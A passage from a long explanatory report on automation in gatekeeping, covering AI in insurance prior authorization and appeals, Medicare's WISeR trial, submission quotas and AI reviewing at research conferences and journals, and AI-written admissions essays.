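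UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage, and no court has ruled on that yet. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gave the plaintiffs access to documents about the program's purpose, its internal oversight and the incentives of the staff who used it, but not to its source code. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to proceed as a class action and required the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. Those dates may slip, because a magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer at a hearing on September 1 and told both sides to propose new deadlines, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

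The 90% error rate that commentators often attribute to nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have better cases than the rest, so the figure doesn't measure how many unappealed denials were wrong. Across all Medicare Advantage plans, patients and doctors won 82% of the appeals they made in 2024, so a reversal rate of 90% would be high but not extraordinary.

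### Hospital billing and AI-written appeals

Hospitals have automated their insurance requests for some of the same reasons. Mello's team assessed AI tools at Stanford Health Care and found that some of the staff who prepare these requests understood very little about how generative AI works. Staff who don't recognize an invented detail in a request may send it to the insurer, just as some self-represented litigants cite invented cases in their filings.

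AI scribes appear to affect revenue much more than working time. The Peterson Health Technology Institute puts the time saved at about two hours per doctor per year. It also describes a hospital group where, after an AI scribe was introduced, established-patient visits billed at the highest level rose by 5% and those at the next level down rose by 7%. Revenue rose by an average of $1,004 a month per clinician, or about $12,000 a year, according to Suki, the company that sells the scribe. The comparison is rough because the time and revenue figures come from different hospital groups.

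Bills can rise without being false. A doctor in a hurry may treat three problems and write down only one. A scribe that records all three makes the bill more accurate, but the same care then costs more.

Patients can now get help with appeals too. Fight Health Insurance, which is free, and Claimable, which has charged about $40 per appeal, use the denial, the patient's medical details and published research to draft appeal letters. Claimable has reported winning around 80% of its appeals, but that figure has no comparison group, and appeals in general often succeed. These services may matter more for people who would not otherwise have appealed, partly because they couldn't understand the insurer's letter.

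Some patients go without care after their claims are denied. In a presentation to state legislators, Carroll (2025) cited a KFF survey of such patients. About 26% reported significant delays in treatment, 24% couldn't get the recommended care and 24% said their health had declined. The survey doesn't show how many of the treatments would have helped.

### If six times as many people appealed

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests. Patients or their doctors appeal 10% of the denials and win 80% of those appeals, so the insurer reverses 80 denials. (These rates are close to those for Medicare Advantage in 2024, when people appealed 12% of denials.) If cheap software leads them to appeal 60% of the denials and they still win 80% of the appeals, the insurer reverses 480.

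Suppose each treatment costs $1,000 and each appeal costs the insurer $50 to review. In the first case, the 920 denials that stand save $920,000 and the 100 appeals cost $5,000, which leaves $915,000. In the second, the 520 denials that stand save $520,000 and the 600 appeals cost $30,000, which leaves $490,000. The insurer saves $425,000 less in the second case, and it has several ways to respond.

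An insurer could deny fewer requests, starting with those it would probably have to approve on appeal. Patients would want this, and it saves both sides the cost of an appeal.

The insurer could use software to handle appeals. Cutting the cost of a review from $50 to $5 would recover $27,000 of the lost $425,000. The insurer would gain far more if the software also rejected more appeals, so regulators should watch the results of automated appeals more closely than their speed.

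Insurers could also demand more documents. A hospital's AI can assemble a longer file in seconds, so this would mainly burden patients and small practices without such software.

Finally, the insurer could cut the rates it pays. If the 1,000 denials came out of 10,000 requests, it now pays for 9,480 treatments, and paying about 4.5% less for each would recover the whole loss. Patients can appeal a denial but not a rate cut, which would also reduce the income of doctors who never had a request denied.

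The success rate probably wouldn't stay at 80%. People tend to appeal when they have a strong case or a determined doctor, so the additional appeals may be weaker. If the extra 500 succeeded only 40% of the time, the insurer would reverse 280 denials in all, and the overall success rate would drop to 47%. The rate would fall further if the insurer stopped making its least defensible denials. But some people with excellent cases give up because they are ill or don't understand the denial letter, and software might help them appeal.

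Appeals alone don't make a wrongful denial unprofitable in either case. If only 10% of patients appeal, a denial that the insurer would be certain to lose on appeal still saves it $895 on average. To remove that gain, a regulator would have to fine the insurer $8,950 for each reversal. If 60% appeal, the average gain is $370 and a fine of about $620 is enough. Cheap appeals would therefore make a modest penalty much more effective by leading more patients to appeal.

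### Faster answers and higher bills

The main account of escalation comes from a private workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute held in January 2026 with leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and government. Several participants described "bot wars", in which each request generated more and more automated messages. One person on the hospital side said, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing."

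The institute concludes that AI is raising medical spending and has not lowered the cost of prior authorization for the system as a whole. The workshop is good evidence of what people in the industry are seeing, but it didn't measure spending. Complete billing data weren't available, and visits were already becoming more complex as the population aged. TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts* mentions a study that put the added spending at $2.3 billion. That estimate appears to come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers.

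Insurers have begun to respond with downcoding and lower payments, which could hurt hospitals that never bought AI scribes. Suppose two hospitals have the same number of visits and each receives an average of $100 per visit, and then AI scribes raise the first one's average to $106. If the insurer cuts its rates by about 3% to hold total spending steady, the first hospital gets about $103 per visit and the second about $97. The second may then buy the software just to recover its lost income, much as fast traders keep paying for speed. Small, rural and independent hospitals are the most likely to lack these tools.

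On the hospital side, clients of Kodiak Solutions, a billing company, got paid sooner in 2025 even though their median final denial rate rose from 2.5% in 2024 to 2.7%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Despite better cash flow, providers missed out on more revenue in 2025*. They also missed out on $48.4 billion that Kodiak thinks they could have collected. Kodiak has an interest in making lost revenue look large, and the figures don't show what part AI played.

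The evidence of faster approvals is also limited. KFF collected figures from 14 large insurers covering about 71 million people and found that the median reply to a standard request took about a day in 2025. KFF thinks AI and electronic requests probably explain part of this speed. But insurers don't have to publish how much longer the slower half of requests take. In a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, the insurer-owned company Optum reported 68% fewer denials for missing information and 88% fewer appeals. These are the company's own results and cover only drug requests at one health system.

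The Optum pilot suggests how automation could reduce the number of rounds. If a doctor asks for 18 sessions of physical therapy and the plan's guideline supports 12, software could show this during the visit, offer immediate approval for the 12 and list what the doctor would need to justify more. This works when the disagreement is about paperwork or a rule the doctor didn't know. It does little in the most expensive cases, where the insurer and the doctor disagree about what the patient needs. Caroline Pearson, the institute's director, told Axios that nobody currently has an incentive to use AI to take friction out of the system. The insurers' trade group replied that its members are simplifying prior authorization and using AI responsibly.

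### Reply deadlines and electronic requests

Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans and private plans in Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, have had seven days to answer a standard request to approve care in advance, instead of 14. The limit for urgent requests is 72 hours. Plans on the federal insurance marketplace still have 15 days for standard requests.

KFF's 2025 figures predate the new limit, so they can't measure its effect. But if the typical reply already took a day, the rule can only help the slow minority of requests. It might also do some harm, because an insurer that hasn't received a document by the sixth day may find it easier to deny the request than to wait. Regulators should therefore check whether denials rise near the deadline.

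KFF's figures are a useful baseline for that.

| 2025, large insurers | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials reversed | Median reply to a standard request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | 1 day |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | 1 day |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% | 0.9 days |

KFF's newer figures cover only the largest insurers and standard requests, so the fall from 82% in 2024 to 67% doesn't mean that appeals have become less successful. The higher rate in Medicare Advantage may be partly due to its automatic outside review, which gives plans a reason to check their own denials carefully. KFF Health News' *AI Streamlines Prior Authorizations And Billing But Raises Costs* cites an analysis in which outside reviewers reversed between 30% and 78% of the denials that reached them.

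From January 1, 2027, the federal rule will also require the insurers it covers to run an electronic connection that lets a hospital's software check whether a treatment needs approval, look up which documents to send, and receive the decision. More than 50 insurers have separately promised to answer at least 80% of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027. A common connection should remove many faxes and typing errors, but each insurer can still decide what counts as medically necessary, so hospitals may have the same disagreements with insurers, only sooner.

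The 2024 rule did not cover drugs. In April 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) proposed that Medicare Advantage plans answer urgent drug requests within 24 hours and standard ones within 72. The proposal would also make insurers publish the number of requests and appeals instead of only percentages. In August KFF still described it as a proposal, so its effects could not yet be measured.

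### Laws that require a human reviewer

Several states have passed laws to keep software from denying care on its own. California's 2024 law bars AI from replacing a clinician's individual decision. Texas's 2025 law forbids automated denials without human oversight, and Arizona and Maryland prohibit insurers from relying solely on AI to deny care on medical grounds. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The National Health Law Program argues that such an order can't override state law by itself, but expects it to make some states more cautious.

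If these laws had covered Michigan's unemployment agency, they would have stopped it from issuing fraud findings by software alone. They might do much less about reviews like Cigna's, where a doctor signed every refusal. A law that requires a signature protects patients only if the reviewer has the time and independence to disagree.

Mello and colleagues worry that an AI-written summary can suggest the answer before the reviewer has looked at the file. They would require insurers to attest that a medical professional has assessed each complex request without seeing such a summary or a recommendation to deny. This would give up some of the time that AI saves. The attestation would also be hard to check from outside, since fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI.

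Public data can't yet show whether the state laws have changed denial rates. The federal reporting rule doesn't require insurers to separate denials that began with an automated recommendation from the rest. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many decisions they reached with the help of technology. Researchers could then compare states with and without such laws.

### Exemptions for doctors with good records

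Exempting doctors from insurer approval removes the need for a request, so neither side has anything to automate. Under a "gold card" program, an insurer exempts doctors if it has approved nearly all their past requests, typically at least 90%. The insurer would have gained little by reviewing their requests.

A 2021 Texas law required many plans to grant such exemptions, but at first only about 3% of the state's doctors qualified. One reason was that a doctor needed at least five requests for the same service within six months. Many doctors order many different treatments and rarely reach five requests for any one of them, even if the insurer approves everything they send.

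Exempting doctors from review can raise an insurer's published denial rate even when it reduces the number of denials. Suppose one group of doctors sends 500 requests and has 5% denied, and another sends 500 and has 15% denied. The insurer's overall denial rate is 10%. If it exempts the first group, its rate rises to 15%, although it now denies 25 fewer requests. To evaluate an exemption, a regulator would need the number of denials as well as the rate. It would also need a sample of the exempt doctors' later treatments, because some may order more once nobody is checking.

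Massachusetts took a simpler approach. After examining detailed data from insurers, it prohibited prior authorization for a wide range of services from doctors in an insurer's network, including physical therapy. For some of these services, insurers had received many requests and approved nearly all of them. Exempting a service helps every doctor who provides it and doesn't require a record on each one, but it also exempts the few who overuse it.

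### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has required prior authorization for very few services. On January 1, 2026, CMS began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of service that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Six technology companies use AI to help review the prior authorization requests. A doctor can skip the request, but the claim is then reviewed before payment, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

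The case for the trial is that unnecessary procedures cost money and can hurt patients. When CMS announced the trial, it cited an earlier one that required prior authorization for regular, non-emergency ambulance rides. According to the Federal Register (2025), the earlier trial did not harm quality of care or access to it, as measured by emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths. But delaying an injection is a different problem from delaying a ride, and the companies in the new trial have a financial incentive that Medicare's usual contractors lack.

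Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Medicare normally pays regional contractors what it costs them to review claims, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the savings. A company earns money from a refusal unless the doctor gets it reversed by resubmitting the request or appealing. A clinician must review every refusal, and poor quality scores reduce the company's pay. However, EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the trial, found that the reduction is only 5 to 10%.

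Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands, and it wrongly refuses 100 requests. If doctors contest ten and win, the company still earns $9,000 from the other 90. A 10% penalty reduces this to $8,100, but approving all 100 would have earned nothing.

The records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more requests than it approved, and CMS told it in March that some of the company's denial patterns raised questions. Still, some refusals were probably right, since CMS chose services it suspected of waste, and others may have been due only to missing paperwork.

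The delays are better documented than the errors. CMS expected decisions within three days, but in February it told the New Jersey company, Genzeon, that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. In Ohio, Innovaccer had warned CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready. Its online portal still wasn't working by the extended deadline of February 5, and CMS later warned that it could withhold the company's payments.

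In an April 2026 survey of 16 Washington hospitals, published in Senator Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. Cantwell describes this in one place as the time to approval and in another as the time to complete the procedure. The University of Washington's hospitals were waiting an average of 15 to 20 days for replies. Cantwell opposes the Medicare trial, and the survey has no comparison with hospitals outside it, but the delays she describes are consistent with CMS's own letters.

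Measured times also depend on which step ends the measurement. A doctor needs a tracking number as well as a decision, and one doctor in Ohio reported waiting more than six weeks for the number. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) describes how members of Congress have asked CMS for better figures. In their letter (Office of Representative DelBene, 2026), they request the time to the company's decision separately from the time until the doctor receives the number. They also ask for denial and appeal rates, because CMS had not released comprehensive data by June.

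Most of the evidence about health effects comes from individual accounts. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington, waited more than seven weeks for a steroid injection that the reviewers refused and then approved on appeal. Back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house while he waited, and he could walk again after the injection. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports similar complaints, along with officials' argument that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs. None of this establishes how often the trial has harmed patients or spared them a useless procedure.

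CMS could find out by comparing patients in the six states with similar patients elsewhere. It would need to count emergency visits and deaths, as in the ambulance trial, and also opioid prescriptions, since some patients may turn to painkillers while they wait. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expected only a modest effect in the first year, so any savings may be hard to detect at first.

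Congress may end the trial before anyone can make that comparison. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had already approved a bill that would cut off the trial's funding. The temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on December 11, 2026. If the trial continues, CMS could remove the incentive to refuse requests by paying the companies for each review, whatever they decide. CMS also plans to test an exemption for doctors with an approval rate of at least 90%, according to Medusind's *AI-driven prior authorization*. Under the present payment scheme, each doctor who earned an exemption would stop sending requests that the companies could profit from refusing.

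## Do limits on submissions improve research review?

An insurer can exempt doctors it trusts from asking for approval, but a journal can't let trusted researchers skip its checks, because readers expect someone to have examined every paper. Many journals, conferences and funders have instead limited how many submissions each person may make. These limits are the most open trial of insulation so far, because the institutions publish their rules, reasons and some of their data.

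In peer review, other people in the field, usually unpaid, read a paper and report on it, and an editor or committee decides whether to accept it. Editors can also turn down an unsuitable paper without sending it to reviewers, which is called desk rejection. In computer science, many of the most important papers appear at annual conferences, where three or four people typically review each one. Most of these reviewers also submit papers, so reviewing takes time away from their own research.

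Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, report that submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026. If each paper gets three two-hour reviews, the 2026 papers took about 184,000 hours to review. The number of reviewers is growing more slowly. At ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language-technology conferences, submissions rose by 62% to 17,087 between the January and May rounds, while the reviewer pool grew by 23% to 10,636 (*An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, 2026).

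AI is only part of the reason submissions have grown. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, says that much of the growth in its field came before AI tools could do much of the work. But *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a study of the journal *Organization Science*, where submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's launch. Most of the increase came from manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, and editors were much more likely to desk-reject those.

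### The new limits

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) introduced a submission quota in July 2026 after submissions tripled in a year. Its editors had noticed many people submitting four to six papers within a week or two. Other organizers have chosen simpler rules.

| Organizer | Limit per person | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| TMLR | 2 papers a year if written alone, up to 9 if each has nine authors | Double for reviewers and editors; desk rejections count |
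| *The Accounting Review* | 8 first-round submissions in any 24 months | – |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART) | 3 papers a year from 2027 | At most 2 desk rejections |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers | Only 1 on which no author is qualified to review |
| STOC 2027 | 5 papers | Public submissions with authors' names and a video |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 6 grant applications a year | – |

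The NIH, which funds medical research, introduced its limit in 2025 after one researcher submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. JPART describes its cap as a one-year pilot, which it will review in June 2027.

TMLR's rule is the most elaborate because it tries to be fair to teams. If a paper counted in full against each of its five authors, it would use up five people's allowances. If it counted as only a fifth of a paper for each, authors could submit far more by adding names. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, designed a family of rules between these two. Each author starts the year with a budget of 2, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

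1 / (1 + 1/2^*p* + 1/3^*p* + … + 1/*a*^*p*).

The journal sets *p* indirectly, by choosing how many papers someone may submit if each has a given number of authors. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow nine papers with nine authors each, which makes *p* about 0.54. A paper then counts as 1 toward the limit for a single author, 0.59 for each of two authors, 0.32 for each of five and 0.22 for each of nine. Someone whose papers all have five authors can submit six a year.

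STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has added requirements that software can't easily meet. Its program committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must therefore include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so colleagues can see what someone sent even if the conference rejects it. But reviewers who know the names may favor famous authors.

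So far the limits have not kept submissions down. STOC's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous conferences. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 submissions for its 2026 conference, and Arbuzov and colleagues expected more than 60,000 for 2027. The totals might have been higher without the limits. But a limit per author does not restrict how many authors submit, and 333 authors with five papers each could have filled STOC's whole list.

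### How a quota could improve what reviewers read

A quota may still improve the papers that reviewers receive. Suppose a researcher has four drafts, with a 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% chance of acceptance. If she submits all four, she can expect 0.75 acceptances, or about 0.19 per paper reviewed. If she may submit only one and knows which is best, she can expect 0.40. Reviewers then have a quarter as many papers to read, and the one they receive is about twice as likely to be accepted as the average of the four.

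If she can't tell which of her drafts is best and picks one at random, she can still expect only 0.19 acceptances per paper submitted. The quota then reduces the work without improving the selection. Even if she chooses perfectly, her expected number of acceptances falls from 0.75 to 0.40, so some good papers will appear later, elsewhere or not at all. A quota of two is a compromise, with 0.60 expected acceptances in total and 0.30 per paper.

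Lawford turns this into a general model. Each author has *M* drafts, may submit *K* of them, and can rank them correctly. She doesn't need to know how good each one is, only which are better. She submits the best *K*, so an additional draft either replaces a weaker one or stays in the drawer. If the drafts' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of what she submits is

1 − (*K* + 1) / (2(*M* + 1)).

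With a quota of two, the average quality of an author's submissions is 0.70 if she has four drafts and 0.86 if she has ten. Without a quota or any other deterrent, she would submit everything and the average would be 0.50 in both cases. In this model, software that produces more drafts therefore raises the average quality of submissions as long as the quota holds. Lawford does not claim that AI improves research, since the extra drafts may all be weak.

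His main result compares the quota with a fee that produces the same number of submissions. Suppose two authors have ten drafts each. If the fee leads them to submit only drafts worth more than 0.80, they submit about two each, with an average value of 0.90. The average under the quota is 0.86. The fee does better because an author with three excellent drafts can pay to submit all three, while an author with none submits nothing.

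But authors may react to the same fee differently. If one has a grant that pays it and submits everything above 0.65, while the other pays out of his own pocket and submits only what is above 0.95, the average falls to about 0.84. The quota is now better. In the model, it is at least as good as the fee when

*σ*² + 2*γ* ≥ *K*(*M* − *K*) / (*M*²(*M* + 1)),

where *σ*² is the variance of the authors' cut-offs (here 0.65 and 0.95) and *γ* is the covariance between an author's cut-off and the general quality of his or her work. With ten drafts and a quota of two, the right-hand side is about 0.015. In the example, *σ*² is 0.0225 and *γ* is zero because both authors are equally good. If better researchers are also more put off by the fee, *γ* is positive and the case for the quota is stronger.

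When authors have more drafts, a fee can also exclude some of them. Suppose half of all authors feel the fee one and a half times as strongly as the rest. Once everyone has 12 drafts, a fee high enough to keep the average at two submissions stops that half from submitting anything. This assumes a limit to how valuable a paper can be. Without one, an author in that half might still pay to submit an extraordinary paper.

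The model is a poor fit for the many researchers who submit each paper as they finish it. They never choose among ten drafts, and if they use up the quota in March, they can't take a paper back when a better one is ready in June. Lawford also assumes that the drafts already exist, but a quota might lead authors to combine two results in one paper or spend longer on each paper, and either change could be good or bad for readers. Rejected or withheld papers may also go to a journal without a quota, which then has to find reviewers for them.

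### Can authors rank their own papers?

The best evidence comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2023, Buxin Su and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to rank them, and 1,342 people ranked 2,592 papers. The papers that authors ranked first received about twice as many citations over more than a year as those they ranked last. The rankings also predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

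In a 2021 NeurIPS survey, the median author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 25%. A quota works despite this overconfidence, because an author who doubles every estimate still ranks the drafts correctly. But the same survey found that when two co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed in roughly a third of cases. Under a quota they must settle the disagreement, and the senior author may prevail even when the junior one is right.

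Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, partly because authors may do more to promote the papers they like best. The ICML authors also had nothing to lose by answering honestly. Under a quota, a professor might submit a student's second-best paper because the student needs a publication to get a job.

ICML now uses authors' rankings of their own papers without limiting submissions. In 2026 it flagged papers whose review scores differed sharply from the authors' ranking, so that a senior reviewer could take another look. This adds reviewing time, but an author who ranks their papers badly doesn't lose the chance to submit. Conferences could also use rankings to test a quota before adopting it. They could ask everyone for a ranking, review all the papers as usual, and count how many accepted papers a quota of, say, three would have kept out.

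### Longer papers

A quota limits the number of papers but not the total work of reviewing them. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) defines the load on reviewers as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. If a conference receives 1,000 papers that need six hours each, the load is 6,000 hours. A quota that cuts the number to 600 does not reduce the load if each paper now takes ten hours.

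A limit on submissions gives authors a reason to make each paper longer or denser, since a more comprehensive paper may have a better chance of acceptance. Software can add experiments, references and appendices with little effort from the author, while people who write without AI have to do that work themselves. Naito expects longer or denser papers even if nobody is trying to get around the rule.

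Patent applicants have behaved similarly. After the European Patent Office began charging more for applications with many claims in 2008, the number of claims fell, but applicants kept the same breadth of protection. Naito also cites evidence that patent descriptions have grown longer for two decades where fees depend on the number of claims and barely on length.

Authors can meet a page limit by writing more densely or moving material elsewhere, which may not save reviewers time. ICLR strictly enforces a nine-page limit on the main text, but a dense nine-page proof can take longer to check than a looser 20-page one. Naito proposes a score that multiplies several counts, such as words, references and figures, each compared with the usual number in the field. A submission with a high score would face an additional cost. He acknowledges that nobody has tested whether such a score predicts reviewing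 time.

Naito also simulated when reviewers would become overloaded, using assumed growth rates. When reading time per paper grew by 10 to 40% a year, capping the number of papers at twice its starting level did not delay overload in the median case. He assumed that running the limit would take some resources away from recruiting reviewers. When reading time didn't grow, the limit prevented overload for all 30 simulated years. Whether a limit works may therefore depend on how quickly reading time grows, but he found no direct evidence on that. Conferences could collect some by asking reviewers how long each paper took.

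### Adding and removing names

Authors can also respond to a limit by changing whose names are on a paper. *Position* (2026), which argues for rewarding good reviewers, gives counts for ICLR 2025. No one was first author on more than seven submissions, but one person was listed as an author on 42. First authors usually do most of the work, so a cap of 20 submissions per author would mostly affect people with a smaller part in each paper. *Position* predicts that teams would remove these names and submit the paper anyway. The author list might then reflect more accurately who did the work, but reviewers would have just as much to read.

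TMLR's rule creates the opposite temptation, to add names, because each added name makes a paper count less toward each author's limit. In Shah's model, the first of *a* authors gets 1 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*) of the credit for a paper. Someone who writes alone can submit two papers to TMLR and get two units of credit. If he adds eight people who did nothing, he can submit nine papers and get about 3.2 units. Shah's strictest rule (*p* = 1) would allow him only five such papers, for 1.8 units. TMLR gave up this protection to be more generous to large teams.

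However, each paper counts against the allowance of everyone named on it, so nine people who could submit 18 papers separately can submit only nine if they all put their names on everything. Padding author lists increases the journal's workload only if the added people wouldn't otherwise have used their allowances. TMLR's authorship rules forbid such padding, and its penalties for evading the quota include lifetime bans, but a false co-author is much harder to detect than a duplicate account.

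ICLR limits new authors to one paper, but a paper doesn't count towards that limit if any of its authors is qualified to review, which generally requires having published at a major conference in the field. An experienced researcher could therefore exempt newcomers' papers by lending their name to them. ICLR admits that this creates an incentive for "gift authorships" and gives it as one reason for its general cap of 20 papers per author, which limits how many papers one researcher can exempt.

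### Large groups and newcomers

Suppose a conference limits each author to 20 papers and a professor's name is on 21. If it rejects one, she loses about 5% of her submissions, but that paper may be the only one its first author, a student, has written that year. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections*, show mathematically that when papers have more than three authors, a conference can't always enforce a limit without hurting people who stayed within it. They suggest choosing which papers to reject so that the harm doesn't fall on authors with few other papers.

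ICLR capped submissions at 20 per author. It says it can hardly imagine one person contributing meaningfully to that many papers, but a lower limit at short notice might have hurt junior researchers who don't control how many papers their professors co-author. A cap this high has little direct effect, since fewer than 0.2% of authors had more than 20 submissions the year before.

The rule for new authors affects more people, and ICLR has better evidence for it. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author who served as a reviewer. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these submissions and accepted the rest at about half the rate for papers by program committee members. Around 40% of these submissions had an author who had submitted several such papers.

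The rule therefore targets a group whose papers were weaker on average and who supplied no reviewers. But ICLR says many of the papers were excellent, and a newcomer with two good papers now has to hold one back or find an experienced co-author. ICLR also concedes that the rule may restrict established scientists from other fields, as well as junior researchers who had good papers rejected by earlier conferences after poor reviews.

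### What a simulation can show

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated several of these rules. In their model, every paper has a true quality, and each reviewer sees it with random error. They set the size of the error to match experiments in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same papers. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

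| Rule | Papers submitted | Reviewing hours per paper written | Top 3% of papers: share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 6.0 | 91% |
| ICLR's rule for new authors | 96% | 5.8 | 89% |
| At least one author with an earlier acceptance | 90% | 5.4 | 84% |
| Two papers per lead author | 76% | 4.5 | 89% |

The quota of two saves about a quarter of the work, and the papers that authors hold back are worse on average than the ones they submit, as Lawford's model predicts. But the final selection doesn't improve, because reviewers still make the same errors with the remaining papers, and about 6% of the very best papers never reach them. The two results are compatible because Lawford measures the average quality of what reviewers read, while Arbuzov and colleagues measure which papers are accepted.

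The simulation assumes that new authors are as able as everyone else and that nobody submits low-effort papers. The papers blocked by ICLR's rule are therefore about as good as the others in the simulation. This conflicts with ICLR's own figures, so the simulation probably understates what the rule achieves. The finding that new authors lead 76% of the blocked papers, although they make up 29% of authors, depends less on their ability. The quota of two looks good partly because Arbuzov and colleagues assumed that authors judge their own papers more accurately than a single reviewer does.

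They also simulated a different way of reviewing, without limits:

1. An optional AI check turns back the fifth of papers that are least ready.
2. One author of each submission has to help with the reading. These authors sort short summaries of other papers, ten at a time, from best to worst, until 20 people have ranked each paper.
3. The top 30% of submissions get three full reviews each.

This approach takes 3.4 hours per paper instead of six. It also accepts 95.5% of the papers whose true quality ranks between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under the current system. Unlike a quota, it increases reviewing capacity as the number of papers grows, because each submission brings a reader.

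These benefits depend on how well people can judge a paper from its summary, and the researchers had to assume how well they can. When they made the rankings three times as unreliable, the 95.5% figure fell to about 86%, still better than today. But the simulation leaves out authors who oversell their work in the summary or rank competitors low on purpose. Authors whose papers drop out early would also lose the written reviews that everyone gets now.

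### AI on the reviewers' side

Other conferences have tried to adapt by giving reviewers AI tools or adding AI-written reviews. The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, which Nitya Thakkar and colleagues describe in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (2025). They randomly chose more than 20,000 reviews, and an AI system sent the reviewers private comments on vague, mistaken or rude passages. Reviewers could ignore the comments, but 27% of those who received them revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative.

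The trial shows that AI feedback can make reviews more useful to authors, but not that it led conferences to choose better papers. The acceptance rate didn't change significantly. The feedback also gave reviewers slightly more work, so it doesn't relieve a shortage of reviewers.

AAAI-26, another large AI conference, added an AI-written review to each of about 23,000 papers. The reviews were labeled as AI-written, included no scores and replaced no human reviewer. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred them to the human reviews for technical accuracy and suggestions for further research. This is a good sign, though a survey can't establish whether the criticisms were correct, and people may like an AI review more when it can't get their paper rejected.

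A conference would save time only if AI reviews replaced some human ones, and a later study suggests being cautious about letting AI models score papers. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Auckland had AI models review ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of the papers.

Requiring ten identical scores is a strict test, and human committees also disagree a great deal, so the result doesn't prove that software is less reliable than people. A conference could also run the model ten times and average the scores at little cost. But averaging won't help if the model always overrates the same kind of paper, and authors could learn to write that kind, much as debt buyers could learn which wording a court's software accepts.

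Some reviewers already have AI write their reviews without being asked to. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews entirely, although ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of AI. ICML allows reviewers to use AI more freely if a paper's authors consent. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports a study of 24,661 submissions in which average scores under ICML's different AI policies differed by only 0.002 points. AI help may make little difference to scores, or reviewers may have used it whether or not the rules allowed it. The averages could also hide offsetting changes, with some weak papers scoring higher and some strong ones lower. To separate these explanations, ICML would need to assign the policies at random and find out how reviewers actually used AI.

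## Admissions, enrolment and examinations at universities

A degree is supposed to show employers what one particular person can do, so universities have to find out whether an applicant wrote her own essay, whether an online student exists, and who did the coursework. This makes their position harder than that of a conference, which can accept a good paper without knowing how much of it software wrote. The checks that catch software can also delay or exclude real people, and universities have so far counted these people much less carefully than the fakes they caught.

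### Essays written and read by AI

Many American universities ask applicants for essays, and a chatbot can write one in seconds. In *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025), Jinsook Lee, AJ Alvero and colleagues compared essays by 30,000 applicants to a selective university with essays from language models. The AI essays used recognizably different language. Telling the models an applicant's sex, race or home region did little to make the essays sound like that applicant's group. But an essay that an applicant drafts and a chatbot improves is probably much harder to recognize.

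In a modest redesign of its admissions rules, Duke University stopped giving essays a numerical score in 2024, partly because of AI. Staff still read the essays, but a polished one no longer adds points to an application.

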